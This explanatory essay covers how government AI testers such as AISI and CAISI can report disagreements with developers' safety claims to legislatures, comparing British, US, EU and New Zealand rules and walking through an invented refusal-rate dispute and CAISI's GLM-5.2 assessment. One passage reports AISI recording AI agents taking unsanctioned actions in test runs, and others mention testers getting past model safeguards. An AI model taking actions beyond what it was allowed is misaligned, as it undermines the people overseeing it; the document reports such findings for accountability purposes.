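# How government technical staff can tell lawmakers that they disagree with industry claims

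## Who advises lawmakers and what they can disagree about

Legislatures make laws on medicines, chemicals and artificial intelligence (AI), but few legislators can judge the technical evidence themselves. Much of that evidence comes from the companies that sell the products, so governments employ scientists, engineers and analysts to check it. These technical staff assess products and technologies but do not decide policy. They sometimes conclude that a company's claim is wrong or poorly supported. Whether legislators learn of that conclusion depends largely on who employs those staff.

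### Three kinds of adviser

Staff of ministries and AI institutes work for the executive, the branch of government run by ministers or a president. They gather evidence and give advice, but others decide whether to act on it. The two main examples in AI are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and look for ways around developers' safeguards. The British government set up AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its current name in June 2025.

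In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department that had housed AISI. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister and the cabinet, according to the official fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*.

Regulators' staff usually belong to the executive as well, but the law gives their agency the power to make a decision about the product. The US Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a medicine, so the sponsor, the company seeking approval, must give the agency's reviewers its trial data. The same power means that a reviewer who doubts a sponsor's claim can ask for another analysis and expect to get one.

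Analysts employed by the legislature do not need a minister's permission to brief a member. They work at the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office in Washington, and at the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology in London. They have no power over products, and most of their evidence is second-hand. The Government Accountability Office has a legal right to see federal agencies' records, but the others rely on published work and interviews with people who may not be free to talk. All three offices must stay neutral between parties because they serve all of them.

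### Why the AI institutes are in a weak position

AISI has no legal power to compel developers to share their models, so it relies on their goodwill for access to the models it tests (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that MPs were already concerned about accounts of developers withholding models they had promised to submit before release.

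Access has improved since then. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in an April 2026 written answer that the institute had tested over 30 models, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By August the institute was getting the main new models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

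Even when AISI gets access to a model, it cannot order a company to act on its test results. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords debate about this limit on 16 June 2026. One peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister did not dispute the account. She replied that AISI had tested both models, that the government had advised companies on the risks, and that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors. By then both models were unavailable worldwide because the US government had used export controls, a power that no testing institute has.

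Narayan has defended the voluntary system. He told MPs in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the leading developers are foreign, and that Britain keeps its "very tenuous" access through "capability, not statute", because AISI is good at the work. Any change has to improve on an arrangement that already works. When a member said that Britain could not stop the models being released, he agreed, saying "We cannot stop those models", and added that it could not stop Chinese ones either.

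This is a fair argument about access, but it does little about a developer that hears a bad result and carries on. The same committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, took up that problem in November. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), it warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the public assessment and the company's assessment differ. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, had already called for a regulator able to compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

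British governments have moved slowly towards legal powers. One promised MPs that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In October 2026 ministers tabled a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The bill that would include the clause had still not passed at the end of November.

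CAISI works on similar terms. In May 2026, NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The notice also reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, which lets testers see the full extent of a model's abilities. In August, the White House added a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but participation is also voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The White House did not disclose the document or its metrics, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

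### From a company's claim to a committee member

In an invented example, a developer called Larkfield releases a model and states in its safety report that the model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with breaking into computer networks. This is a self-reported result, meaning one that a company publishes about its own product. Larkfield wrote 1,000 test requests, ran them, marked the answers with its own software and counted 10 harmful ones. A Larkfield executive then repeats the figure to a parliamentary committee.

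A government institute can check the figure only if Larkfield cooperates. Suppose Larkfield hands over the 1,000 answers and the model. Institute staff mark the answers again and count 40 harmful ones, including 30 that Larkfield's software had passed, which gave all but one step of an attack. The staff put the refusal rate at 96 percent.

They tell Larkfield about the fault first. This is the usual order. NIST (2026), in slides on CAISI's partnerships, listed "confidential sharing of evaluation results" with developers as a way to improve safeguards. Larkfield may well repair the fault, which would benefit the model's users. But the repair would also make the finding easier to leave out of any public account, because it would describe a version no longer on sale.

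A text or testimony then needs clearance, which is review and approval by superiors or the centre of government before it leaves the executive. A manager might ask whether the agreement with Larkfield allows publication or whether the details would help attackers, and might also consider that a minister praised Larkfield last week. A committee member who receives nothing cannot tell which of these was the reason.

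What finally arrives varies a good deal, to judge by the British record of 2026:

- In January a member of Parliament asked whether four named companies had given AISI their latest models before release. The government declined to give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- In July the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI. The request went unconfirmed for almost two months, and the institute then offered a date in a parliamentary recess, as the committee's chair complained in a letter to its director: Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*.
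- The National Cyber Security Centre (2026), another technical body inside government, wrote about advanced AI models directly to the chair of the Treasury Committee, which published the letter.
- In late November AISI's two directors briefed the Prime Minister in a letter: de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham quoted it to the Liaison Committee, which questions prime ministers, and asked the institute to publish it that afternoon, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

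The November letter is the fullest of these. MPs could read the institute's own words because the Prime Minister wanted them to.

### Four kinds of disagreement

"The institute disagrees with Larkfield" could mean several things, and officials are freer to say some of them than others. The main constraint is neutrality, the duty of officials to serve any elected government equally. This duty usually bars them from giving personal views on policy, though the formal rules differ between countries.

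Staff may disagree with a company about a measured fact, as when Larkfield counted 10 harmful answers and the institute counted 40. Anyone with the transcripts and the marking rules can check who is right, and the answer doesn't depend on which party governs. Neutrality is therefore a very weak reason to withhold the result. If a committee never hears the figure of 96 percent, the more likely reason is a confidentiality clause or a refusal at clearance.

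Even when both sides accept a fact, they can disagree about what it implies and how sure they can be, which are questions of judgment as well as data. Larkfield might accept the recount and reply that 96 percent is still a strong result. Institute staff might answer that attackers try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 4 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 percent. At Larkfield's original 1 percent, it would be roughly 40 percent. Larkfield could object that attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will tend to refuse it again, and that few criminals would know what to do with the answers.

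The results of real tests are open to the same kind of dispute. In July 2026, eWEEK reported, AISI recorded AI agents taking unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' protective filters to test the limits of what they could do, so the rate is weak evidence of how often agents would do this for ordinary customers. An official can properly explain all of this to a committee, as long as they state the uncertainty along with the estimate.

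Technical staff can disagree with a company about whether the evidence is enough for a decision. Deciding whether a result of 96 percent is good enough to release a model requires a threshold. Where the law sets one, as it does for medicines, a reviewer who finds the evidence insufficient is applying a standard that legislators chose. Britain has no such standard for advanced AI, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed missing definitions of acceptable harm first among ten gaps. An AISI official who calls the evidence insufficient therefore has to choose a threshold, and a minister may interpret that choice as a policy view. It is safer to make a conditional statement, such as "If Parliament wants fewer than one harmful answer in 1,000, these tests do not show that the model achieves it."

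**What the law should be.** Staff can describe how a rule requiring an independent test before release might work and what it would cost. Whether Parliament should adopt such a rule depends on how much risk, delay and expense the public should bear. Neutrality matters most on this question, because an official who answers it takes sides between elected politicians. The committee made a similar distinction, saying that government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society accepts.

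AISI's November letter went far along this scale. Its directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee them, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That is a judgment about implications, and it states how confident they were. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, which is a judgment about sufficiency. They did not propose a law in either statement, and Burnham set out the policy himself, as principles for an international agreement.

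### Safety-led and industry-led positions

Lawmakers also want to know whose interest shaped the advice. A position is safety-led if its evidence and burden of proof follow from the aim of preventing harm. A position is industry-led if its evidence or burden of proof comes from firms with a commercial stake. Both terms describe the position, regardless of who states it. Four features help to tell them apart.

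| Feature | Typical safety-led position | Typical industry-led position |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Tests by people with no stake in sales | The firm's own tests, or those of testers it selects |
| Outcome measured | Harm, including under determined misuse | Performance and safety in expected use |
| Burden of proof | The developer must show that the product is safe enough | The government or a critic must show that it is harmful |
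| Interest | Fewer injuries, attacks or accidents | Sales, speed to market, lower costs |

Actual positions are often mixed. In the Larkfield case, both sides used the same 1,000 answers as data but disagreed about the outcome measured, specifically whether an attack plan with one step missing counts as harmful. A legislator who asked only who ran the test would not have learned about this disagreement.

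The labels "industry-led" and "safety-led" do not show who is right. A firm knows its product better than anyone and may have the best data on it, and a safety-led test may use conditions so severe that they rarely occur outside a laboratory. The industry-led label does justify asking to see the method, which matters more in AI than in most fields. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) contrasts AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, whose makers cannot certify their own safety, and argues that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because AISI and CAISI also test models, but both still depend on the companies for access.

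Government agencies can share industry's interests, so legislators should not assume that a government adviser starts from the aim of preventing harm. The first aim NIST listed for CAISI was to support the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the US economy, and the Commerce Secretary made the center industry's main point of contact in government. Its staff may still measure rigorously.

Companies sometimes press for safety rules. The Federation of American Scientists counts private industry among the groups that now favour testing independent of the developers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Such a rule could reduce a real danger, but it could also benefit a leading firm by making it harder for rivals to catch up. A committee can ask about both effects.

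## The rules on what officials may tell a legislature

Suppose the committee that heard Larkfield's figure of 99 percent invites AISI to give evidence. The obvious witness is the person who re-marked the 1,000 answers. Whether that person appears, and how much they can tell members about the figure, depends on rules the executive wrote for its own staff. Every country faces the same difficulty in writing such rules, because the official knows the facts but a minister or president has to answer for the policy.

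### Britain: officials speak for ministers

Civil servants work under the Civil Service Code, which has had a statutory basis since 2010 and sets out four values: integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Honesty and objectivity support telling a committee about a bad test result. Officials must set out facts truthfully, must not knowingly mislead Parliament, and must not ignore inconvenient facts when giving advice. But integrity includes a ban on disclosing official information without authority, and impartiality means neutrality.

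Since 1980, officials have had more specific guidance on Parliament, which people in government call the Osmotherly Rules after the civil servant who drafted it. The government's page *Departmental evidence and response to select committees* (2010) lists the edition of 17 October 2014 as the latest, so an official invited to give evidence today would work from the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014).

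Under this guidance, officials attend as representatives of their ministers and under their directions. They must tell the minister about the invitation and the evidence they intend to give. If a committee asks for a particular person, ministers should try to agree, but they can propose someone else or offer to come themselves. A committee that still insists can order the official to attend and ask the House of Commons to enforce the order. That would be very unusual, and the official would still be under the minister's instructions at the hearing.

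Ministers can also clear written evidence. In the hearing, officials should keep as far as possible to fact and explanation. They can describe a policy, the government's reasons for it and how far it has worked. They should avoid discussing the merits of alternative policies or what they advised ministers. If members press them, officials should reply that the question is for the minister.

Much of this guidance allows officials to report technical findings. The Cabinet Office asks them to be as forthcoming as they can, and to withhold nothing that a member of the public could get through a freedom of information request. An official who later discovers a factual error in their evidence should tell the committee as soon as possible. Departments must not discipline anyone for giving evidence to a select committee, since the House might treat the punishment as contempt. An official who quietly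 emails the transcripts to one friendly MP could not count on this protection.

How strictly the rules apply also depends on the kind of body. AISI's staff now work in the Cabinet Office, the department that issued the guidance. Staff of arm's-length public bodies are usually not civil servants, although the Cabinet Office wants them to follow the same principles. Non-ministerial departments, such as the Competition and Markets Authority, are not headed by a minister, and their officials can answer to a committee for their own decisions. If Parliament gives AISI the statutory footing ministers once promised, its legal form will affect what its directors can tell MPs.

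Rules on speaking outside the legislature are less settled. In 2025 the Institute for Government, a think tank, campaigned against internal guidance that banned senior officials from speaking at certain events. It welcomed ministers' clarifications that October (Markson, 2025, *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public*). The Cabinet Office was still working on new guidance in March 2026, when a minister declined to give a timetable (Thomas-Symonds, 2026, *Civil Servants*).

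### The British duty of candour is not yet law

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would place public authorities and officials under a legal duty of candour. Its supporters call it the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster and officials' long failure to tell the truth about it. An earlier version, which Burnham introduced as an MP, fell at the 2017 election. *Duty of candour* (Markson, 2026) reported that MPs approved the present bill in July 2026. The House of Lords debated it on 1 September, when Alton gave a speech on it (*The Hillsborough Bill*, 2026). On 26 November the UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page still listed it as a bill, with a Lords text of 21 October as the current version.

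Even if the bill passes, its central duty may do little for select committees. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), which cover the text that left the Commons in July, the duty applies to public inquiries and investigations of deaths, such as inquests. Officials would have to come forward with relevant information, point out what is most significant and correct errors. Anyone who broke the duty to impede an inquiry could go to prison for up to two years. The definitions do not include select committees. Ministers could extend the duty to some other kinds of investigation by regulation, but nothing in the notes suggests that this power is meant for Parliament's committees.

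Two other requirements in the bill could have more effect on a hearing. Each public authority would have to adopt a code of ethics that expects staff to act with candour in their work and sets out the disciplinary consequences of failing to do so. An official who wanted to disclose a finding could cite that code to a reluctant manager.

The bill would also make it an offence to mislead the public, but only if the conduct involves significant or repeated dishonesty about a matter of significant public concern, causes or could cause harm, and departs significantly from the proper exercise of the person's functions. The Ministry of Justice gives the example of a department covering up the harmful consequences of a policy. An official who left one test result out of an answer would probably fall well short of this threshold.

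### The United States: clearance through the White House

In the United States, more offices review testimony before it is given. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, controls it through Circular A-19. Under the circular's 1979 text, agencies must send OMB their draft testimony, proposed bills and reports on pending bills before sending them to Congress. OMB circulates each draft to other interested agencies, collects their objections and tells the agency that wrote it whether it conflicts with the president's programme. If it does, the agency cannot send it to Congress.

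A CAISI witness's draft would go through NIST and the Commerce Department before it reached OMB. Reviewers at each stage can soften its wording, and the committee normally sees only the final version. OMB softened a government scientist's climate testimony in 1989.

Clearance cannot cover the answer to a question a senator thinks of during the hearing. A senator who asks "Did your staff get the same figure as the company?" may therefore learn more from the answer than from ten pages of prepared testimony. Written answers sent after the hearing go back through clearance.

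Congress has exempted some agencies from this process. By statute, no one in the executive branch can require the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation or certain other financial regulators to submit testimony for approval, provided the testimony states that the views are the agency's own and do not necessarily represent the president's. The law does not cover CAISI, but it shows that a disclaimer can replace clearance, because members know whose view they are reading and the president is not committed to it.

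Officials sometimes cite the ban on lobbying with public money as a reason for caution. The main statute forbids using federal funds for messages designed to influence legislators on legislation, but it lets officials communicate with a member at the member's request, or with Congress through official channels. The Justice Department has interpreted the ban as aimed mainly at large publicly funded campaigns that urge citizens to press their representatives. Annual spending laws add similar restrictions. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken them by linking from its website to advocacy groups' pages that urged readers to contact Congress, which is very different from answering a committee's question about a test.

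A 2008 Commerce Department order on public communications, Department Administrative Order 219-1, gives CAISI's researchers more freedom outside the hearing room. It has a special category for research results of the kind scientists ordinarily publish. The head of the researcher's own agency, or a delegate, approves written work in this category and cannot refuse approval because of what the research implies for policy or budgets. Researchers can also state their scientific conclusions, as long as they make clear when these are not the department's.

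A text loses this treatment if it discusses policy, budget or management, or if it contains proprietary or classified information. The restriction on proprietary information seriously limits CAISI, because developers lend it unreleased models under agreements. Its staff are freest to write about models that anyone can already use. Once they publish such a paper, a committee member can quote it to the witness, whatever changes OMB made to the testimony.

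### The European Union and New Zealand

Unlike British officials, who need permission to speak, EU officials have a right to freedom of expression under Article 17a of the Staff Regulations, subject to loyalty and impartiality. An official who wants to publish something about the Union's work must first inform their institution. To stop publication, the institution must show within 30 working days that the text is liable to seriously prejudice the Union's legitimate interests. If it does not reply in time, the official can publish.

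The right does not allow officials to disclose unpublished information from their work without authorisation. An engineer at the European Commission could therefore publish an argument based on public tests but could not reveal the results of a confidential one. The right also does not cover formal testimony. When a European Parliament committee of inquiry asks to hear an official, the official's institution chooses who appears, and that person speaks on its behalf and follows its instructions.

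New Zealand's rules look similar to Britain's at first sight. Under the Public Service Commission's *Officials and Select Committees Guidelines*, public servants appear on behalf of their minister, who can decide which of them attends. The department clears written evidence at an appropriate level, and with the minister if necessary. Officials must "spring no surprises" on the minister, even when they appear in a personal capacity.

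British officials can explain why the government chose a policy but should avoid discussing the merits of the alternatives, whereas New Zealand officials can discuss the alternatives the government considered but should avoid justifying its choice. If New Zealand officials think they should withhold something, they are to tell the committee that they will ask the minister, rather than refuse outright. The committee can also take evidence in private, which keeps it confidential until the committee reports, or in secret, in which case only the House can release it. That could help with test results that a company considers commercially sensitive. A committee cannot demand new research from witnesses, so it could ask for the results of a test that officials had already run but could not order another.

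The most important difference is that New Zealand officials often advise the committee considering a bill. They comment on the evidence others have submitted, recommend amendments and write a departmental report, which must cover every relevant issue raised in submissions and hearings. They must not mislead the committee, hide relevant information or distort what a submission argued. Commenting on a false claim in a company's submission is therefore part of an adviser's job. The minister keeps some control, and can limit the advisers' role or withdraw them if a serious disagreement over policy persists.

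| System | Who chooses the witness | Who approves the text | Do technical findings need approval? | Can the official give a labelled personal view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The minister, though a committee can name someone and, in the last resort, order attendance | The minister, or officials on the minister's behalf | Yes, for disclosure of unpublished results | Not on government policy |
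| US (CAISI) | The agency, in negotiation with the committee, which can issue a subpoena | The Commerce Department and OMB | Yes: from NIST for research papers, from OMB for prepared testimony | On scientific conclusions, yes; on policy, only as a private citizen |
| EU | The institution | The institution | Yes, if unpublished | In the official's own publications, after notice; not as the institution's witness |
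| New Zealand | The minister, usually through the department's chief executive | The department, and the minister if necessary | Yes, though officials should normally supply existing results on request | In a personal capacity, after warning the minister |

### One finding in five wordings

The rules are easier to compare on a single finding. Here are five things that a member of the institute's staff might tell a committee about Larkfield, each going further than the one before:

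1. **Result:** "In our test, the model gave harmful answers to 40 of 1,000 requests."
2. **Correction:** "Larkfield told you that the number was 10. That is wrong, because its software passed 30 answers that gave all but one step of an attack."
3. **Implication:** "Someone who kept trying would probably get useful help, so these safeguards are weak protection against a determined attacker."
4. **Sufficiency:** "The evidence is not good enough to justify releasing this model."
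5. **Legislation:** "You should pass a law requiring an independent test before release."

The table assumes that the official is speaking at a hearing as a member of staff, and that no confidentiality agreement covers the test.

| Wording | Britain | US (CAISI) | EU | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Yes, with authority to disclose | Yes, after clearance if in the prepared text | Yes, if published or authorised | Yes, after telling the minister |
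| Correction | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, and an adviser on a bill should cover it |
| Implication | Yes, as explanation | Yes, as a scientific conclusion | Yes, if within instructions | Yes |
| Sufficiency | Doubtful without a legal standard | Only as a cleared agency position | Only as the institution's position | Doubtful without a legal standard |
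| Legislation | **Stop:** refer to the minister | **Stop**, unless the administration supports the law | **Stop**, unless the institution supports the law | **Stop**, unless the government supports the law |

The largest change comes when an official moves from saying what a finding implies to judging whether the model is safe enough, because the official is then deciding how much risk is acceptable rather than describing the model. Britain sets no legal threshold for that risk, so the official is safer making a conditional statement that leaves the threshold to members.

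Members can help by asking officials about facts rather than policy. In all four systems, an official is likely to decline to answer "Should we require independent tests?" A member could instead ask, "Would an independent test before release have found these 30 answers?" The official can use the institute's own recount as evidence for the answer, and the member can then draw the conclusion about the law.

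An official who feels strongly that a law is needed has other options in some places. In the EU, they could write an article, give notice and wait 30 working days before publishing it. In New Zealand, a department needs a Cabinet committee's approval to make a submission on a bill, but an official acting in a personal capacity does not. American federal employees can write to their representatives in their own time. Officials cannot use confidential test results in any of these cases, so their public argument may have to leave out its strongest evidence.

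### The dispute over the British rules

In November 2012 the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, rejected the idea that the Osmotherly Rules should affect whom select committees call as witnesses. It pointed out that the rules were internal to government and that Parliament had never accepted them.

The House of Lords Constitution Committee reached a similar view in the same month in *The accountability of civil servants*. It described the rules as executive guidance for civil servants "and no more", which in no way restricts what select committees can do. Bernard Jenkin, then chair of the Commons committee on public administration, went further in his evidence, calling the rules "a fiction created by the executive" to excuse not sending the right people. The Lords committee recommended that the government send named senior officials when asked, unless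 there were exceptional reasons not to, and publish future editions of the rules in draft so that Parliament could comment.

Governments reply that an elected minister has to answer for policy, which is difficult if the minister's own staff dispute it in public. If officials could give their own views, committees would look for disagreements between them and the minister, and ministers would have a reason to prefer advisers who agree with them. Confidentiality has a similar purpose, since officials may give franker advice if they do not expect it to appear in a transcript. Two former heads of the civil service, Lords Wilson and Turnbull, told the Constitution Committee that you could not change one part of the relationship between ministers and officials without affecting the rest.

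This argument is persuasive about policy advice, and the peers largely accepted it. They proposed that committees should occasionally be able to obtain such advice, but that ministers should decide when, and civil servants should not disclose it themselves. The argument is weaker for technical evidence. The Constitution Committee noted that government scientists had sometimes freely disclosed their scientific advice to committees, and that the boundary between advice and factual background can be unclear. It also found it absurd that a strict reading of the rules could leave a committee with weaker access to official advice than a member of the public using the Freedom of Information Act.

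The 2014 edition was stricter in one respect. The 2005 text asked officials to avoid discussing the merits of alternative policies "where this is politically contentious". The 2014 text drops that condition and adds officials' advice to ministers to the list of things to avoid. Under the 2005 wording, an AISI scientist could have argued that the choice between two ways of testing a model was uncontentious and therefore open for discussion, but that argument is harder to make under the 2014 text. In 1990 the Commons Procedure Committee had already worried that a review might produce new rules that looked less restrictive but that government would apply to the letter.

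The 2014 edition also made a concession that could be useful for AI. Officials in charge of major projects must now account to committees for their own decisions in carrying out those projects. They can disclose when a minister or another official intervened in a way that affected a project's cost or timetable, and their own advice about the change. A published appointment letter sets out this personal responsibility. The government could give AISI's directors a similar letter covering test results. The directors would then answer for how the institute ran a test and what it found, while ministers would still answer for deciding what to do about the findings.

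The dispute over whether the rules bind Parliament has less practical effect than either side suggests. The rules do not bind Parliament, and a committee can order an official to attend, but the official is still bound by them and depends on the department for their career. The official may therefore attend and still refer every substantive question to the minister.

### Does neutrality require silence about a false claim?

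In Britain, the Cabinet Office restricts what officials may say about their personal views on government policy, but Larkfield's count is a matter of fact, so the restriction does not cover it. The Civil Service Code also forbids officials from knowingly misleading Parliament. If a member asks whether the institute's result matched the company's, answering "broadly, yes" would breach the Code.

The case for silence is strongest when a minister has repeated the company's figure, because correcting Larkfield then means contradicting the minister, and the opposition will certainly notice. But the embarrassment comes from the minister's mistake, and the remedy is for the official to tell the minister before the hearing, so that the minister can correct the record first. Under New Zealand's rule against surprises, the official would also warn the minister, which is reasonable, but the rule does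 not permit misleading the committee.

Officials could also lose their neutrality by correcting claims selectively. If AISI publicly contradicted only the companies that ministers were quarrelling with, other parties would be right to distrust it. It can guard against this by running the same test on every developer's model and reporting all results in the same form, including those that support a company's claim. Its corrections also need to be accurate. An official who called a claim false when it rests on a disputed definition of harm would be overstating the finding. In the Larkfield case, the accurate statement would be that the two counts differ because the company did not count answers with one step missing.

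Security and confidentiality can still justify withholding a result. A committee should ask which reason applies, because it can address a security risk by hearing the evidence in private and a confidentiality clause by asking the company to waive it. If officials say only that they must stay neutral, the committee can reasonably object that the rules don't require them to withhold a result for that reason.

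Under the British rules, officials have to correct errors in their own evidence, but nobody has to volunteer a correction to a company's. If the committee hears only from Larkfield and never asks the institute, members will still leave believing the 99 percent figure, even if everyone in government follows the rules. New Zealand comes closest to closing this gap, because officials advising on a bill there have to comment on what companies told the committee.

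## AI test reports that set the government's result beside the company's claim

A published report can correct a company's claim even if no committee invites the agency to give evidence. The most useful kind prints the company's claim next to the agency's own finding and points out where they differ, so committee members don't have to know in advance that anyone disputes the claim.

The clearest example in AI is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. CAISI could therefore test the model without asking Z.ai for access, and finished testing on 8 July.

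### How CAISI laid out the disagreement

CAISI covered four subjects and opened each with a summary table. Every table has a row for CAISI's overall assessment, a row for its results and a row for the developer's self-reported results. In condensed form, they look like this:

| Subject | CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 | Z.ai's own claim |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capabilities | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release; similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 | The strongest open-source model on standard coding tests, roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
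| Cyber capabilities | Probably the highest of any open-weight model at its release; similar to Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026 | None |
| Agent security (resistance to attacks that hijack an AI agent) | Probably better than other open-weight models | None |
| Safeguards | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused to help develop working attacks on software flaws | None |

The empty cells show that Z.ai had published no results on three of the four subjects, including the two that matter most for misuse. A legislator who read only the company's announcement could easily have missed this. Z.ai may have run such tests privately.

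On coding, where Z.ai had made a claim to check, CAISI added a comment agreeing that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model. But on a software-engineering test that CAISI had written itself, it measured the model's capabilities as "significantly lower than Opus 4.6's". Opus 4.6 is older than both of the Anthropic models that Z.ai had chosen for comparison. CAISI was right to report both findings, because simply calling Z.ai's claim false would have been inaccurate.

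The same layout would suit the Larkfield case, with the two refusal rates in separate rows and a comment giving the reason for the gap. CAISI reported only results and corrections. It did not say whether GLM-5.2 was safe enough to release or what Congress should do about it.

News coverage before CAISI's report was closer to Z.ai's account. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on tasks that a model carries out by itself. It also cited two security companies that had found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. CAISI tested a different skill, turning a known vulnerability into a working attack, and found the model well behind. Both findings could be correct, so it helps to ask which skill "cyber capability" refers to in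 any headline.

### Why the contradiction is credible

A government agency can be wrong about a product, and an American agency has an obvious stake in how a Chinese competitor performs. CAISI gave readers several ways to judge its work for themselves.

The test behind the disagreement, PortBench, is private. CAISI gives a model a working command-line program and asks it to rewrite the program in another programming language. The score is the percentage of hidden checks that the new version passes. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a model may already have seen the answers to a published test, in which case its score would partly measure memory. SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used coding test, has this weakness because its 489 problems come from public software projects.

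But because PortBench is private, neither Z.ai nor a committee's own adviser can check it for mistakes. CAISI could reduce this problem by letting an outside expert inspect the test in confidence.

A low score can also come from a fault in the tester's setup. To rule this out, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one on graduate-level science and one on competition mathematics, and got the same results. Its copy of the model was evidently working properly. But these tests require short answers, whereas PortBench requires a long series of actions using software that CAISI supplied. GLM-5.2 might have done better with different software. Reproducing one of Z.ai's coding scores would have been stronger evidence that the setup was not at fault.

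CAISI also disclosed its settings, most of which were fair to Z.ai. It ran the compressed version of the model that Z.ai appears to offer customers, with the developer's recommended settings. For the mathematics tests, it used Z.ai's own instructions to the model. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without those instructions.

CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards for the capability tests, which favoured those models. The results therefore compare the most the models can do, rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. This difference probably matters a lot for cyberattacks and very little for rewriting a harmless program.

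Readers can also judge CAISI's confidence from its wording. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model and that it "appears potentially more robust" against some attacks than other Chinese open-weight models. It stated its finding about Opus 4.6 without a qualifier like these. A legislator who quotes the report should keep the qualifiers, because dropping "probably" would present a judgment as a fact.

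### Is the difference between two scores real?

GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 ± 4.5 on PortBench, and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 ± 4.0. How likely the gap is to be due to chance depends on what the ± means, which the table does not define. It could be a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, or a 95 percent margin, which is about twice as wide.

The chart of the same results labels its error bars as standard errors, and a quick calculation supports that reading. On SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 ± 2.0 on 489 problems. If each problem is simply passed or failed, the standard error is

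√(0.753 × 0.247 ÷ 489) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points.

That matches the printed figure. A 95 percent margin would have been about 3.8.

To compare two scores, we need the standard error of the difference between them. If the chance errors are independent, this is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(4.5² + 4.0²) ≈ 6.0 points.

The gap on PortBench is 60.7 − 41.7 = 19.0 points, or a little over three standard errors. The 95 percent range for the true gap is 19.0 ± 11.8 points, or about 7 to 31. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would appear about once in 600 comparisons. Both models attempted the same tasks, so their errors are probably somewhat correlated, and a task-by-task comparison would usually give a narrower range.

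The gap is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but it does not refute Z.ai's claim, because the company had itself placed GLM-5.2 below Opus 4.8. The comparison with Opus 4.6 does contradict the claim, but CAISI plotted that model's PortBench score in a chart without printing the number. Readers therefore cannot repeat the calculation for Opus 4.6, as they can for the models in the results table. CAISI could fix this by adding a column for Opus 4.6 to the table.

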